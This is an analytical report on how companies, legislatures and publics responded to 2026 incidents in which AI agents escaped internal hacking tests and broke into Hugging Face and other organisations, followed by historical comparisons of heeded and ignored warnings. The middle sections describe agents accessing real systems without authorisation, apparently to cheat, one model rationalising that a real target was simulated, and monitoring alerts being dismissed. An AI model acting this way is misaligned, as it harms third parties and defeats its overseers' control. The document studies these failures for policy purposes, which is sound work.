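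These are only two cases, and they differ in many ways. But the accident with no detectable victims changed its industry far more than the pandemic changed preparations for the next one. A large number of deaths is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a strong response.

### Predictions to compare with 2026

- Companies: If Shlegeris is right, a developer whose AI tries to escape or attacks someone will soon be running similar models again, before anyone has agreed on the cause. If AI companies learn from accidents as aviation does, the developer will let outsiders study the records and wait until engineers can explain what happened.
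- Legislatures: Research on focusing events predicts new laws mainly where organised supporters already have a bill. Elsewhere legislators will hold hearings, or pay for the damage and do little to prevent more. After a shock like Sputnik, they may spend more on building AI.
- Heads of government: If they need only to understand the threat to their own lives, they will accept costly limits on AI before it has killed anyone.
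- Public opinion: The Lemoine effect predicts that each incident will cause less alarm than an equally serious one before it. If experience accumulates, concern will grow with each incident.
- Experts: Yudkowsky's argument predicts that they will go on disagreeing about what the incidents mean, however many there are.

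## What changed after AI agents broke into real systems in 2026?

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI had attacked its systems. Five days later OpenAI admitted that the attackers were its own agents, AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills internally without their usual safeguards. The agents escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to cheat, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI took several days to notice, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*.

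The break-ins seem to have done limited damage, so they were close to the warning shot many people had been waiting for. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation called them a "warning shot" and urged the government to act before a preventable disaster.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

OpenAI's agents also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company then reviewed its models' earlier activity. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. "Unauthorised" is a broad term, so some of these actions may not have been break-ins.

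OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to search its own records. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, beginning in April. Anthropic managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. On 4 August the British AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests.

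Three Claude models were involved in the break-ins Anthropic found. The oldest carried on after recognising that its target was real. Another considered that its target might be real but reasoned its way back to believing that everything was simulated. The newest stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. This could mean that better models behave better, but Anthropic warned against concluding much from three cases.

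Both companies had missed signs of trouble. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its automated monitors had flagged some faulty training tasks, but human reviewers had dismissed the alerts as false alarms. Anthropic later added that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

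The main responses up to early December were these:

| Date and event | Response | Cost to the responder | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July: OpenAI admits the break-in | Pauses some training for two weeks and its largest planned run for longer | "Great cost and delays", with no figure | Largest run restarted 28 August; extra monitoring stayed |
| 23 July: Anthropic finds its own cases | Stops hacking tests; pauses riskier training tasks | Several weeks' delay to some work | Tests and most training had resumed by 31 August |
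| 23 July: two days after OpenAI's admission | Two congressmen introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | Little | Still in committee in late November |
| 28 July: AI employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" | Over a thousand sign | Little | Company leaders took up the idea |
| 12 September: Amodei calls for a slower pace | Altman agrees and promises access for outside evaluators | Some loss of secrecy | Both companies kept releasing models |
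| 20 September: another OpenAI model gets onto the internet | Pauses training of its most capable models | Lost time against competitors | 11 days |
| Late September: GPT-6.1 Astra does badly in safety tests | OpenAI shelves its release | A flagship launch | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |
| 25 September: after a US-China summit | The United States announces an AI dialogue and a channel for incidents | Little | Next exchange due by November |
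| 29 September: White House accord | Six companies promise controls and audits | Auditors and staff time | First deadlines fall on 31 December |
| November: Democrats win Congress | Members propose powers to block dangerous models | None yet | Bills and drafts |
| By early December: Anthropic prepares its next model | Delays pretraining by at least six weeks | Probably its largest sacrifice | Too early to say |

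### What the companies gave up

OpenAI's summer pause applied to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company said it slowed down because of the break-in and early evidence that its next flagship, Astra, might be able to attack well-defended systems without human help. Axios suggested in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that this was the first time a frontier developer had publicly slowed a model because of its hacking ability.

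OpenAI didn't say how much the pause cost, but it estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If running a model during training costs $1 million, monitoring it adds about $200,000. OpenAI has to pay this for as long as the monitoring continues, so the monitoring is better evidence of a lasting change than a pause that ended after two weeks.

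OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and six days later began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it had trained in its biggest run so far. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had rated the model "Critical" for hacking, its first model to get that rating, and judged its safeguards sufficient for release.

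OpenAI had some evidence for that judgement. It built a test modelled on the July break-in and ran it without the usual safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in July, went after forbidden targets in 56% of attempts, and Astra never did. But OpenAI ran the test itself and designed it after learning what had gone wrong. Less than three weeks after the launch, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to reach the internet.

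This time OpenAI paused both training and internal use of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents attack its own defences, and that they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed on 1 October. Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research reported other weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

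OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company heeding a warning in these months. It gave up a flagship launch because, in internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Seven weeks after news of that decision broke, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026). This was its first public model rated "High" for its ability to speed up AI development (InfoCity, *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol*, 2026).

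A good safety process should lead a company to fix a fault and then release the product, but a company that fixed only the visible symptom would also go on to release it. Outsiders could help to tell which happened by testing GPT-6.2 Astra in situations that OpenAI had not prepared it for.

OpenAI paused training twice, for a total of 25 days, in the four and a half months after its admission in July. In the same period it released two flagship models, 75 days apart. The November model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, according to OpenAI's own figures. OpenAI evidently remained among the leading developers despite pausing on its own for a few weeks.

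The commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* suggests that Anthropic's pauses that summer were probably smaller, though it notes that the company said little about its halt to training. Anthropic made its larger changes in the spring, before any break-in was public knowledge. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month because it was producing them faster than employees could check them, and it found faults in more than 10% of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new features.

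Anthropic therefore made considerable sacrifices to act on its own warnings, but the incidents still happened. In the spring, it had concentrated on training and internal systems and overlooked tests run with outside partners. The models reached the three organisations during those tests.

In early December, Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reported that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment. Delaying pretraining postpones everything after it, so this is probably a bigger sacrifice for Anthropic than the summer's pauses were.

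### Asking to slow down together

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July warned that some companies might be close to automating AI research completely. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of AI development and check that everyone was complying, but they did not ask their employers to stop. Some of Anthropic's senior leaders signed too.

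Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar case in his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators, the only one of the three steps it could take alone. Altman made the same promise and agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay.

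Altman and Brockman went further on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each capability threshold. OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which is roughly how poorly a model predicts the next word of a text, alongside other tests. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* notes that OpenAI regards perplexity as its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Perplexity alone would make a poor limit, because later training can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text.

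This proposal resembles the conditional pledge that could get both firms out of their race, since each would accept limits if the others did. But so far neither company has had to give anything up under it. OpenAI also argued in September that the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI. At the same time, it reported that its typical researcher was using more than $600 worth of agent computing a day. A company might ask for rules while moving as fast as it can, either because it feels trapped in a race or because it expects the rules never to arrive.

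### The White House

Trump responded to the incidents without agreeing to slow anything down. On 29 September he signed a voluntary accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and vowed never to "stifle" AI. The accord relies mostly on internal and external auditors, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

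Five days later, Trump announced a task force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). By mid-October it had told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). On 3 December the task force and the companies set the first deadlines. Each company agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each would also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then.

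Hiring an auditor costs these companies little, but audits could still matter if the auditors see enough to find faults and can publish them. The government may also have more influence in practice than the accord gives it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a proposal to require federal approval before release as, in effect, formalising the administration's current approach. If companies already wait for the administration's approval, the practice constrains them, but a president can end it at any time because it is informal.

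### What worried the public

A survey published in June, before the break-ins became public, found that 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing "too quickly". In September, after two months of news about rogue agents, 64% told AP-NORC it had been developing "too fast". The two polls are not strictly comparable, but the one-point difference is not evidence that the incidents changed many minds.

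Their concern did begin to influence votes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called "AI and data centers" a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Because that phrase combines two subjects, the 56% could include people worried about their electricity bills, people who feared human extinction, and investors who wanted more data centres built.

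Other evidence suggests that data centres accounted for much of it. Voters passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict them. On 18 July Americans held 142 protests against data centres in 42 states, mostly over electricity prices, water, noise and a lack of local say. Governor Hochul of New York imposed a one-year moratorium on large new data centres that summer. The moratorium may slow AI down more than the White House accord does, but if she imposed it because of electricity bills, she was not heeding a warning about loss of control.

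On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that would protect households from some of the cost of powering data centres. Proposals on retraining workers who lose their jobs to AI are also before Congress. AP reports that Americans also overwhelmingly want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. But people can see data centres and their effect on electricity bills, while nobody outside a few companies had watched an agent escape.

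Concerns about data centres and about advanced AI can still reinforce each other. William Lawrence won a House seat in Michigan by campaigning mainly against local data centres, and he also wants a pause in AI development. Some people may have voted for him because they were worried about their water supply, but he will also vote on legislation about superintelligence.

### Congress after the midterms

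Lau and colleagues report that the Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. The Democrats take control in January. The new members will include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53.

These majorities are too small to override a presidential veto, so a safety law needs either Trump's signature or many Republican votes. An override takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. The Democrats would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

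In November a bipartisan House caucus on AI safety and innovation launched with more than two dozen members. They plan to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions. But a caucus cannot pass bills, and Democrats disagree about whether AI needs its own committee. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming speaker, declined in October to rule out a select committee. Some incoming committee leaders then lobbied against one because it would take over part of their work. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee but lost the party leadership to Chuck Schumer, who has not stated his position.

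The proposals became much stronger in the autumn. Hashim and colleagues compare three, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
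| Federal requirement | Models must meet safety standards | Approval before release | No binding safety standards |
| Republican backing | One House member | None | None formally for the new version |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Amodei and the employees asked for. It would let the government limit how fast a developer's models improve and require people to keep meaningful control of AI research. Most of it would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost at once. If OpenAI kept up its autumn pace of one flagship model every 75 days, it would release about seven more in those 18 months.

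The AI Kill Switch Act was a quick response, but it might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in, the event that brought it into the news. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Homeland Security Department order them to do so. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it applies only to systems offered to others and to incidents outside structured testing. The break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

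By early December Congress had passed none of these bills, and the main American rules on catastrophic risk still came from the states. More states have been passing AI laws, which puts pressure on Congress to set a common standard. The federal government issued one relevant binding rule in November, but it dealt with Chinese developers who rent restricted chips through data centres abroad.

### How much did the incidents cause?

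Some of these responses clearly came from the break-ins. Anthropic says it searched its records because of OpenAI's disclosure, and it stopped its tests the day it found signs of trouble. OpenAI is unlikely to have rebuilt its test environments so urgently without the attack on Hugging Face. It might have slowed Astra anyway, because it had already decided that a model with "Critical" hacking ability needed stronger safeguards during development. Its framework for such decisions developed from the earlier warnings about catastrophic risk.

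Other responses began too early to have been caused by the break-ins. Anthropic's freeze on training tasks began in April. The organisers of 142 protests must have started work well before 18 July, when the public did not yet know that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, based on a draft they had published in June. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's admission, but the bill includes cost thresholds and daily fines, so work on it had probably started earlier. The break-ins probably gave these legislators an audience for ideas they already had, much as Kingdon's theory predicts.

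The election seems to have changed the terms of proposed federal AI legislation. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in mid-September, two months after the break-ins, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let Washington block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws. In December, none of the three leading proposals would override stronger state laws. The break-ins cannot easily explain this difference by themselves, because they happened before both dates. The Democrats' victory is a more likely cause. But OpenAI's September escape, Amodei's essay and Jacob Coxon's resignation also happened between the two dates or just before, and the December proposals came from different legislators.

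A scandal at Nvidia that had little to do with rogue agents added to the pressure. In late October the New York Times reported that American officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang. Huang acknowledged an affair but said he had not known of any link to Chinese intelligence or of chips being diverted to China. He resigned, and the board reinstated him after Trump lobbied it. The clearest result was a bipartisan push to restrict chip exports. Elizabeth Warren also used the case to argue that technology executives cannot regulate themselves, and AP reports that the hearings made Congress feel more urgency about AI in general. Anger about chips may therefore contribute to the passage of a safety law.

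Without the break-ins, the companies would probably have paused less, and the Democrats would probably still have won. It is harder to say whether the new majority would have cared about loss of control or only about electricity prices.

### How the predictions did

Buck Shlegeris expected a developer to run similar models again before people agreed on what had gone wrong. Anthropic largely did so. When it announced on 31 August that tests and most training had resumed, it was still investigating whether its models had known that their targets were real. OpenAI also restarted quickly, after tightening its security. But both companies published far more than he might have expected, and both used outside investigators. They shared their records somewhat as the aviation industry does after a crash, but they did not wait for the inquiry to end before restarting.

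Congress had bills ready but passed no safety law in four and a half months. That is too short a time to count against the research on focusing events. Congress took about 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act after the Exxon Valdez spill, and the same timetable for AI would run to December 2027. If the new Congress has passed nothing by then, despite available bills and a worried public, the theory will look much weaker for AI.

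The least accurate prediction so far has been that heads of government would act once they understood the danger to themselves. Trump met the chief executives, set up a task force and opened talks with China, but he accepted no limit on development that required a major sacrifice. Its defenders can say that he doesn't yet understand the danger. That may be true, but they would have to explain how anyone could tell whether he understands it, other than by waiting for him to act.

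Under the Lemoine effect, people would care less with each incident. The polls on speed show neither a fall nor a rise in concern, but no pollster asked the same question after each disclosure. Legislators' proposals grew stronger between July and December, which fits the idea that experience accumulates, although the election explains part of the change.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that experts would go on disagreeing has held up, though Anthropic is an exception. On 30 July it described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. A month later it blamed poor security and two alignment problems, one of which it called "motivated reasoning". It later described severe misalignment that its own checks had missed. Anthropic had good reason to prefer its first explanation, but it moved towards a more worrying one as it studied the evidence.

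## What has made decision-makers act on a warning?

Studying their own incidents made Anthropic's staff more worried about them. Economists have tested whether evidence also changes what elected officials do, though on more routine subjects than AI.

### Officials and evidence

Hjort and colleagues ran their main experiment at a 2016 convention for Brazilian mayors. They randomly chose 881 of the 1,818 mayors who had confirmed they were coming and invited them to a 45-minute session about research. A presenter explained that people are more likely to pay their taxes if the town sends them a reminder letter, described the trials that had found this, and handed out a printed summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked officials in both groups of towns whether they sent such letters.

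In the towns whose mayors had received no invitation, 32% did. Attending the session raised the figure by 10 percentage points. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors turned up, however, so the average effect of an invitation was smaller:

0.379 × 10 ≈ 3.8 percentage points

The 881 invitations led about 33 more towns to send the letters, which is a good result for a 45-minute session. Mayors who could not run again seemed to respond as much as those who could, so the prospect of re-election doesn't explain the result.

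In a separate experiment, 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, gave up the equivalent of about $36 on average to learn what a study of early childhood programmes had found. Most then moved their estimates towards the finding, though about a quarter did not change them. Vivalt and Coville had found that good news moved officials more than bad news, but Hjort and colleagues saw little sign of this bias. Their results were imprecise, so the two studies may not really conflict, but together they make it seem less likely that the bias is a fixed habit of people in government.

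American cities give less reason for optimism. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 cities had run with a "nudge unit", a team that tests small changes to the way governments communicate with residents. The cities had asked for this evidence and it concerned their own residents, but they adopted the change they had tested in just 27% of cases. The strength of the evidence made little difference. Collins (2024) points out in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges* that cities adopted 25% of the changes whose measured effect was negative.

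The best predictor of whether a city kept a change was whether the trial had altered a letter the city already sent or had created a new one. Cities kept about two-thirds of the changes to existing letters but only about one in eight of the new mailings. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this mainly to organisational inertia. An existing letter goes out every year anyway, now with the better wording, but somebody has to find staff and money for a new one, so it may not be sent even if nobody doubts the evidence.

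A reminder letter costs very little and brings in money. A mayor can order it alone and cancel it the following year, and no industry lobbies against it. Slowing AI development would be expensive, no single official could do it, and some of the richest companies in the world would object. Hjort and colleagues leave open whether information would be enough to bring about more expensive policies. Their experiments show that politicians sometimes act on evidence, but give little basis for judging whether evidence alone could persuade them to act against an industry like this one.

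Some AI safety measures can be added to work that is already under way. European legislators, for example, added duties for general-purpose AI models to a bill they were already considering.

### Briefing lawmakers about superintelligence

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, had no contacts in Parliament when it began briefing British politicians in the autumn of 2024. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes 140 introductory meetings she held for the group up to February 2026. Of these, 126 were with politicians and the rest were with their staff.

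She asked them to sign a short statement. It repeats the 2023 claim that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, adds that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and calls on Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. The first MPs and staff to see it told her that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction".

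*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a post by lgonza and a co-author, reports that 125 politicians had signed in support of ControlAI's campaign by 5 May 2026. Ninety-three sat in the House of Commons or the House of Lords, and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Nearly half of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. About three full-time employees did the outreach.

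García Martínez found the first ten signatures the hardest to get. After forty or fifty, signatories began introducing her to colleagues and the campaign spread faster. At the end of July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still gave the total as "more than 125", so either growth had slowed or ControlAI had not updated its count.

These numbers come from the campaign itself, and lgonza and the co-author acknowledge that their group collaborates with ControlAI. They put the signatories at 8.9% of all parliamentarians, but the 93 at Westminster make up only 6% to 7% of the two Houses. There was also no comparison group. Politicians who agree to meet people warning of extinction are probably easier to persuade than those who decline, and some might have signed without a briefing. ControlAI could measure its effect by randomly choosing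 which of the remaining MPs to approach first, then comparing what the two groups later said and did in Parliament.

Labour had promised binding regulation of the most powerful AI models in its 2024 manifesto, so Labour MPs who signed the statement were only asking the government to keep that promise.

In September 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Offenders could face large fines or prison, and the government would have to seek a worldwide ban, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). This was not many fewer than the 93 who had signed the milder statement, so most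 supporters were evidently not put off by a much more demanding request. However, the two lists may overlap only partly, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in the meantime, which may have increased support.

The law has not changed. The government declined to support the bill, and British bills from individual MPs rarely pass without that support. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that ministers were exploring narrower measures. In March, with ControlAI's help and the support of 11 MPs, Sobel had also proposed an amendment to let a minister shut down data centres in an AI emergency. The government has since rejected such a "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

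One reason may be that ControlAI mostly met people who could not make the decision. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, British ministers had at least 530 recorded meetings about AI with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI. Ministers heard one side of the argument far more often than the other, though this does not prove undue influence, since meeting companies is part of their job.

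In November the British government began to act. On the 18th the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report on the gaps in British safeguards. The committee wants a safety bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator that could pause high-risk training (Society for Computers & Law, *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*). On the 30th Burnham told MPs that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He wants the G20, a group of large economies, to reach an agreement on AI when Britain hosts its summit in 2027 (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). He will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

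None of this has required Burnham to give up much yet. But he went much further than his government had in September, and he gave two reasons. He quoted a letter from the government's own AI Security Institute, whose staff believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than oversight, though they were highly uncertain. He also pointed to a recent cyberattack on the welfare ministry that AI may have assisted. ControlAI's briefing of the Prime Minister's office may have made him more willing to listen, but the warning he cited came from people who worked for him. This fits Meyer's research on war, which found that decision-makers listen most to warners they already know.

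Lawmakers may have influenced a company too. *One year of PauseAI UK*, an account of another campaign, describes an open letter from MPs after Google DeepMind failed to give the institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. Google may have planned to do so anyway, and it had already promised what the MPs were asking for.

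### Did anyone try slowing down?

In December 2022, Katja Grace, co-founder of AI Impacts, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down without trying. She wrote that they worked on making AI safe and assumed that slowing it down was either impossible or too hostile to developers whose cooperation they needed.

Grace answered the first assumption with a list of technologies that people had restrained despite their value, including human cloning, geoengineering and nuclear power. American regulators stopped human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria for decades, though strep A was killing about 500,000 people a year. She cited these decisions, without praising them, as evidence that societies give up large benefits, sometimes for bad reasons, when something seems dangerous or improper.

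She also doubted that AI was a true arms race. Countries in an arms race expect the winner to be better off, but someone who thinks the winner's own AI will probably kill everybody has little reason to hurry. She thought it should be possible to convince many more people of this, and that campaigners had given up on persuasion too early.

Some of her examples are more useful than others. Cloning people offers little profit and no military advantage, so its absence is weak evidence that governments could restrain AI. Nuclear power is a better comparison because it promised enormous amounts of energy, but much of the restraint there came from high costs and weak demand.

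Grace's complaint was fair when she wrote it, but it is now out of date. Campaigners have since tried an open letter, and OpenAI and Anthropic have paused some of their work for a few weeks, though these provide little evidence of what a negotiated agreement could do.

### Four earlier warnings

Two famous warnings that led to costly action make a useful comparison with two that did not.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone in the stratosphere, which protects people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. CFCs are so stable that they reach the stratosphere intact. Sunlight there breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone without being used up, so one chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

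Manufacturers disputed the theory that CFCs damage the ozone layer, but the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve their use of CFCs. They signed before scientists had shown conclusively that CFCs caused the hole. DuPont, the largest producer, earned only about 2% of its revenue from CFCs and could hope to sell the substitutes.

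The United States also had good reason to act whatever other countries did. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) cites US government estimates that the treaty would cost Americans about $21 billion and bring them more than $3 trillion in benefits. Acting alone would still have brought them over $1 trillion.

The year 2000 computer fault arose because programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many machines would read 2000 as 1900. Peter de Jager, a computer consultant, publicised it in a 1993 article called *Doomsday 2000*. Companies and governments then spent roughly $300 billion to $600 billion on repairs, and very little went wrong on the day. The economist John Quiggin later argued that much of this spending was wasted, because countries that had prepared far less also had few problems. But the fault was real, and it caused a laboratory computer in Sheffield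 to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women and give more than 150 of them wrong Down's syndrome test results.

On 11 June 1945 seven scientists on the American atomic bomb project, led by James Franck, urged the government not to drop the bomb on Japan without warning. They proposed demonstrating it in a desert or on a barren island. They argued that a surprise attack would start an arms race, and that other countries might need only three or four years to overcome the American lead. Franck took the report to Washington, but it is unclear whether the Secretary of War read it. On 16 June a panel that included Robert Oppenheimer advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later.

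Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, argued at a meeting of central bankers in August 2005 that fund managers' pay encouraged them to take risks that brought steady profits in most years and ruinous losses in a few. He warned that if enough of them took such risks, banks might stop trusting one another and lending between them could freeze. He called the probability of a catastrophe small but growing. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, told the meeting that the premise of Rajan's paper was "largely misguided", but lending between banks began to freeze two years later.

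| | Ozone | Year 2000 fault | Franck Report | Rajan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of evidence | Laboratory chemistry, later a measured hole | Anyone could set a computer's clock forward and look | A forecast of how governments would behave | A theory of incentives, with some data |
| Cost of acting | Small for the main producers | Very large, but spread widely | Perhaps a longer war | Profits and bonuses in a boom |
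| Available substitute | Ready for sprays, in development for the rest | Corrected software | A demonstration, which other scientists doubted would work | Pay tied to long-term results |
| Deadline | None | 1 January 2000 | A few weeks | None |
| Who bore the loss | Everyone, including citizens of the countries that acted | Mostly whoever failed to prepare | Japanese civilians, then everyone in an arms race | Largely borrowers, workers and taxpayers |

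Cost alone does not explain the difference, since the year 2000 computer repairs cost more than halving the use of CFCs. A deadline does not explain it either, since the ozone treaty had none and the Franck Report's deadline worked against it. The computer repairs had to be finished before the harm came, but when the Franck Report was written in June 1945, the deadline was the date when the army would be ready to use the bomb, so slow discussion favoured using it.

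The people who paid to protect the ozone layer or repair computers expected to suffer if they did nothing, and acting didn't stop them from running refrigerators or payrolls. In finance, the people who would have had to give something up to heed the warning could do well even if it was right. Lucian Bebchuk and colleagues calculated in *The Wages of Failure* (2010) that the top five executives at Bear Stearns and at Lehman Brothers, two banks that collapsed in 2008, together took out about $2.4 billion in bonuses and share sales from 2000 onwards. But this comparison covers five features and only four cases, so the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

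### Whom to believe

Richard Clarke, a White House official who had tried to interest his superiors in al-Qaida before September 2001, wrote *Warnings* (2017) with R. P. Eddy to help leaders recognise the next person worth hearing. They studied people who had correctly predicted disasters, such as the flooding of New Orleans in 2005 and Bernard Madoff's fraud, and drew up about two dozen criteria in four groups:

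- The warning: whether a response is available, whether such a thing has ever happened before, and whether it sounds outlandish.
- The decision-makers: whether anyone is clearly responsible, whether they understand the subject, and whether the remedy offends their politics.
- The person warning: whether he or she is a proven expert who reasons from data, questions received opinion and feels personally responsible.
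- The critics: whether they are experts themselves, whether they have a stake in the answer, and whether they demand certainty before anyone acts.

Clarke and Eddy applied the list to dangers that had not yet arrived, including AI, for which they considered Eliezer Yudkowsky a possible prophet. AI does badly on the first two groups of criteria because the catastrophe has never happened, it sounds like the plot of a film, and in most countries no official is responsible for preventing it. But the criteria are much more useful for explaining why people would ignore a warning than for judging whether it is true.

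The bigger difficulty is hindsight. Clarke and Eddy started from disasters and worked back to whoever had predicted them, so they left out similar people who predicted disasters that never came. Suppose 1,000 people each warn of something different and 20 are right. Of those 20, 15 fit the profile, and so do 98 of the 980 who are wrong. Someone who studies only the disasters finds that three-quarters of the true prophets fit. But the chance that a person who fits is right is

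15 ÷ (15 + 98) ≈ 13%

That is much better than the 2% for warners in general and would justify paying for an investigation. How much more it justifies depends on how bad the disaster would be.

Meredith Whitney, a bank analyst and one of the prophets in the book, correctly warned in 2007 that Citigroup was in trouble. In 2010 she predicted 50 to 100 or more sizeable defaults by American cities, counties and other local governments, but defaults on that scale never came. She had the same expertise and independence both times, so those qualities could not have shown which warning was right.

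People can act on a false warning for the same reasons they act on a true one. When President Ford's advisers were warned about swine flu in 1976, a vaccine was available, the flu season gave them a deadline, and the programme would protect the same people who paid for it. The advisers acted quickly, but there was no epidemic.

### Where AI fits

The evidence about AI is now somewhere between the evidence on ozone before 1985 and the evidence in Rajan's paper on financial risk. AI agents have broken out of tests and attacked companies, so misbehaviour is no longer theoretical. But nobody can test in advance what a superintelligent system would do, the way programmers tested for the Y2K bug by setting clocks forward. Forecasts of an AI race also depend on how people will behave, as the Franck Report's forecast of a nuclear arms race did. Governments sometimes act without complete proof, as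 they did when they signed the Montreal Protocol.

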